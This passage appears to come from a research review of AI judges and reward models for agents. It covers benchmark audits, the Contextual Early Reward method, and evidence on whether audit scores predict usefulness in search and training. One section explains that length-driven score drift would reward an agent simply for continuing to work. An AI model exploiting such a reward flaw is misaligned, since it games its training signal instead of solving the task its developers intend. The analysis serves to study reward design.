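Step-level models built for mathematics or web browsing scored close to chance. Li and colleagues had trained the top-ranked model, a small one, on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox, which helps to explain its lead on BFCL. On GTA and ToolTalk, which were not in its training data, it also did much better than the Qwen model it started from.

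The BFCL column is puzzling because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, two of the three models that verified the labels, chose the "correct" action less than half the time in the test. Perhaps the verifiers had disagreed on many of the BFCL cases. Or the models may have been more willing to approve an action when the question presented it as the better one. In either case, the BFCL labels deserve less trust than the 96% figure suggests.

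### A score that rises with the length of the run

All these audits compare a judge's verdicts with fixed labels, but developers often use scores from different points in the same run. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. Its method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), predicts from an unfinished run whether a coding agent will succeed. A language model compares several unfinished attempts at the same task and writes criteria for judging them, such as whether the agent has found the cause of the bug. A judge scores each attempt on every criterion, and the weighted average of these scores is the early reward.

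A test of whether the method could also score steps used one run by the Nemotron 3 Ultra agent on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The judge scored each run after every ten steps, without seeing other attempts.

| | At step 10 | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.431 | 0.852 |
| Cross-entropy against the final result | 0.755 | 3.514 |

The final results were the same in both columns, so the rise in the mean score is an error. If each score were the true chance of success, scores would rise for some runs and fall for others as evidence came in, but the average would stay at the agent's success rate. This agent solves about 59% of the tasks, so the average score was too low at step 10 and far too high at step 100.

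Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes. Scoring every run 0.5 would produce a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the judge did worse than that from the start. A failed run with a score of 0.97 adds about 3.5 to the total before averaging, so an average of 3.5 over all the runs means the judge was wrong about many runs while almost certain.

A likely reason is that a longer run contains more visible work, such as edits and tests, even if the agent misunderstood the bug at the beginning. If the judge's score at step t is the true value plus an error that depends only on length,

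score = V(hₜ) + bₜ,

then comparing two attempts at step 40 cancels b₄₀. Comparing one attempt at step 40 with another at step 80 does not. Nor does using the change in score as a step reward, because the change includes bₜ₊₁ − bₜ. Here the mean score rose by 0.42 over 90 steps, so an agent trained on such changes would earn reward simply for continuing to work.

Yao and colleagues conclude that CER can compare attempts of the same length but is not suitable "as a general process reward model". Correcting the scores separately at each step could remove the drift but would require a group of attempts at every step.

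The method works well when used at a fixed length. In a search experiment, the agent wrote eight continuations every 20 steps and the judge chose which to extend. With a budget of 60 steps, the selected runs solved 67.6% of the tasks, compared with 58.6% for a random choice and 63.4% for the best competing method. The judge-guided search also used about a third as many tokens as the competing method, which had to wait for every attempt to finish.

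### Whether audit scores predict usefulness

A judge can score well in an audit and still be useless for selection. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its attempts at easy tasks and 10% at hard ones. A judge that accepts every attempt at an easy task and rejects every attempt at a hard one is 90% accurate. But it gives all attempts at the same task the same verdict, so it can't help choose among them.

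Li and colleagues avoid this problem by having models choose between two actions from the same history. They also tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts usefulness by letting different models guide best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL. More accurate models brought larger gains, and those below 50% accuracy often made the agent worse. This is the clearest evidence that an audit can predict usefulness, although the audit and the search used tasks from the same two collections.

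*AgentProcessBench* reports a similar test on GAIA. Five judges each chose among eight attempts at every question, first using only their predictions of which attempts had succeeded, and then also using their step labels to choose among the predicted successes.

| Judge | Step accuracy on GAIA | Right answers, predicted result only | Right answers, result and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
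| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.8% | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.2% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 53.1% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 48.3% | 37.7% | 43.4% |

Adding step labels helped all five judges. However, a majority vote without any judge got 49.1%, and perfect selection would have reached 77.4%. More accurate judges generally chose better, but the two DeepSeek versions scored 15 points apart despite having nearly the same step accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, which would mean that the two versions differed by eight questions and that Gemini trailed the better DeepSeek version by three.

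The results of an audit on one agent's runs may also not apply to another's. Shum and colleagues' reward model for software tasks raised one agent's success rate by more than ten points in their own tests. When Yao and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts by two newer agents, it beat random choice by only about three points with each. They suggest that the newer agents' runs differed too much from those it was trained on.

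A judge with a modest audit score can still be useful in training. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent on attempts that stopped after 40 steps, using only the early reward. Among pairs of attempts with different test results, this reward was higher for the better attempt only 60.9% of the time. But the agent solved 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete runs and their test results, and its training used about half as many tokens.

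The low agreement is partly due to a flaw in the measure. Suppose two unfinished attempts have true success chances of 60% and 40%. If exactly one succeeds, it is the better one with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69%, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in 31% of such pairs. The early reward also helped where test results gave no training signal. In 43.8% of the groups, all eight attempts would have had the same result, but the method could still train on most of these groups.

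The 1.9-point lead is small, and the reported margins of error don't cover differences between training runs. The agent may also have benefited from the knowledge of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the criteria for each training task after seeing past attempts and their test results.

There is little evidence that better audit scores lead to better training. Shang and colleagues' scorer beat SeekJudge in the audits and as a source of training rewards, but the difference in training was within the noise. *CUARewardBench* does not show whether its unanimous ensemble would improve training, because the Youtu-Agent Team did not train an agent with it. The ensemble discards runs on which its three judgements disagree, and an agent might learn most from those runs.
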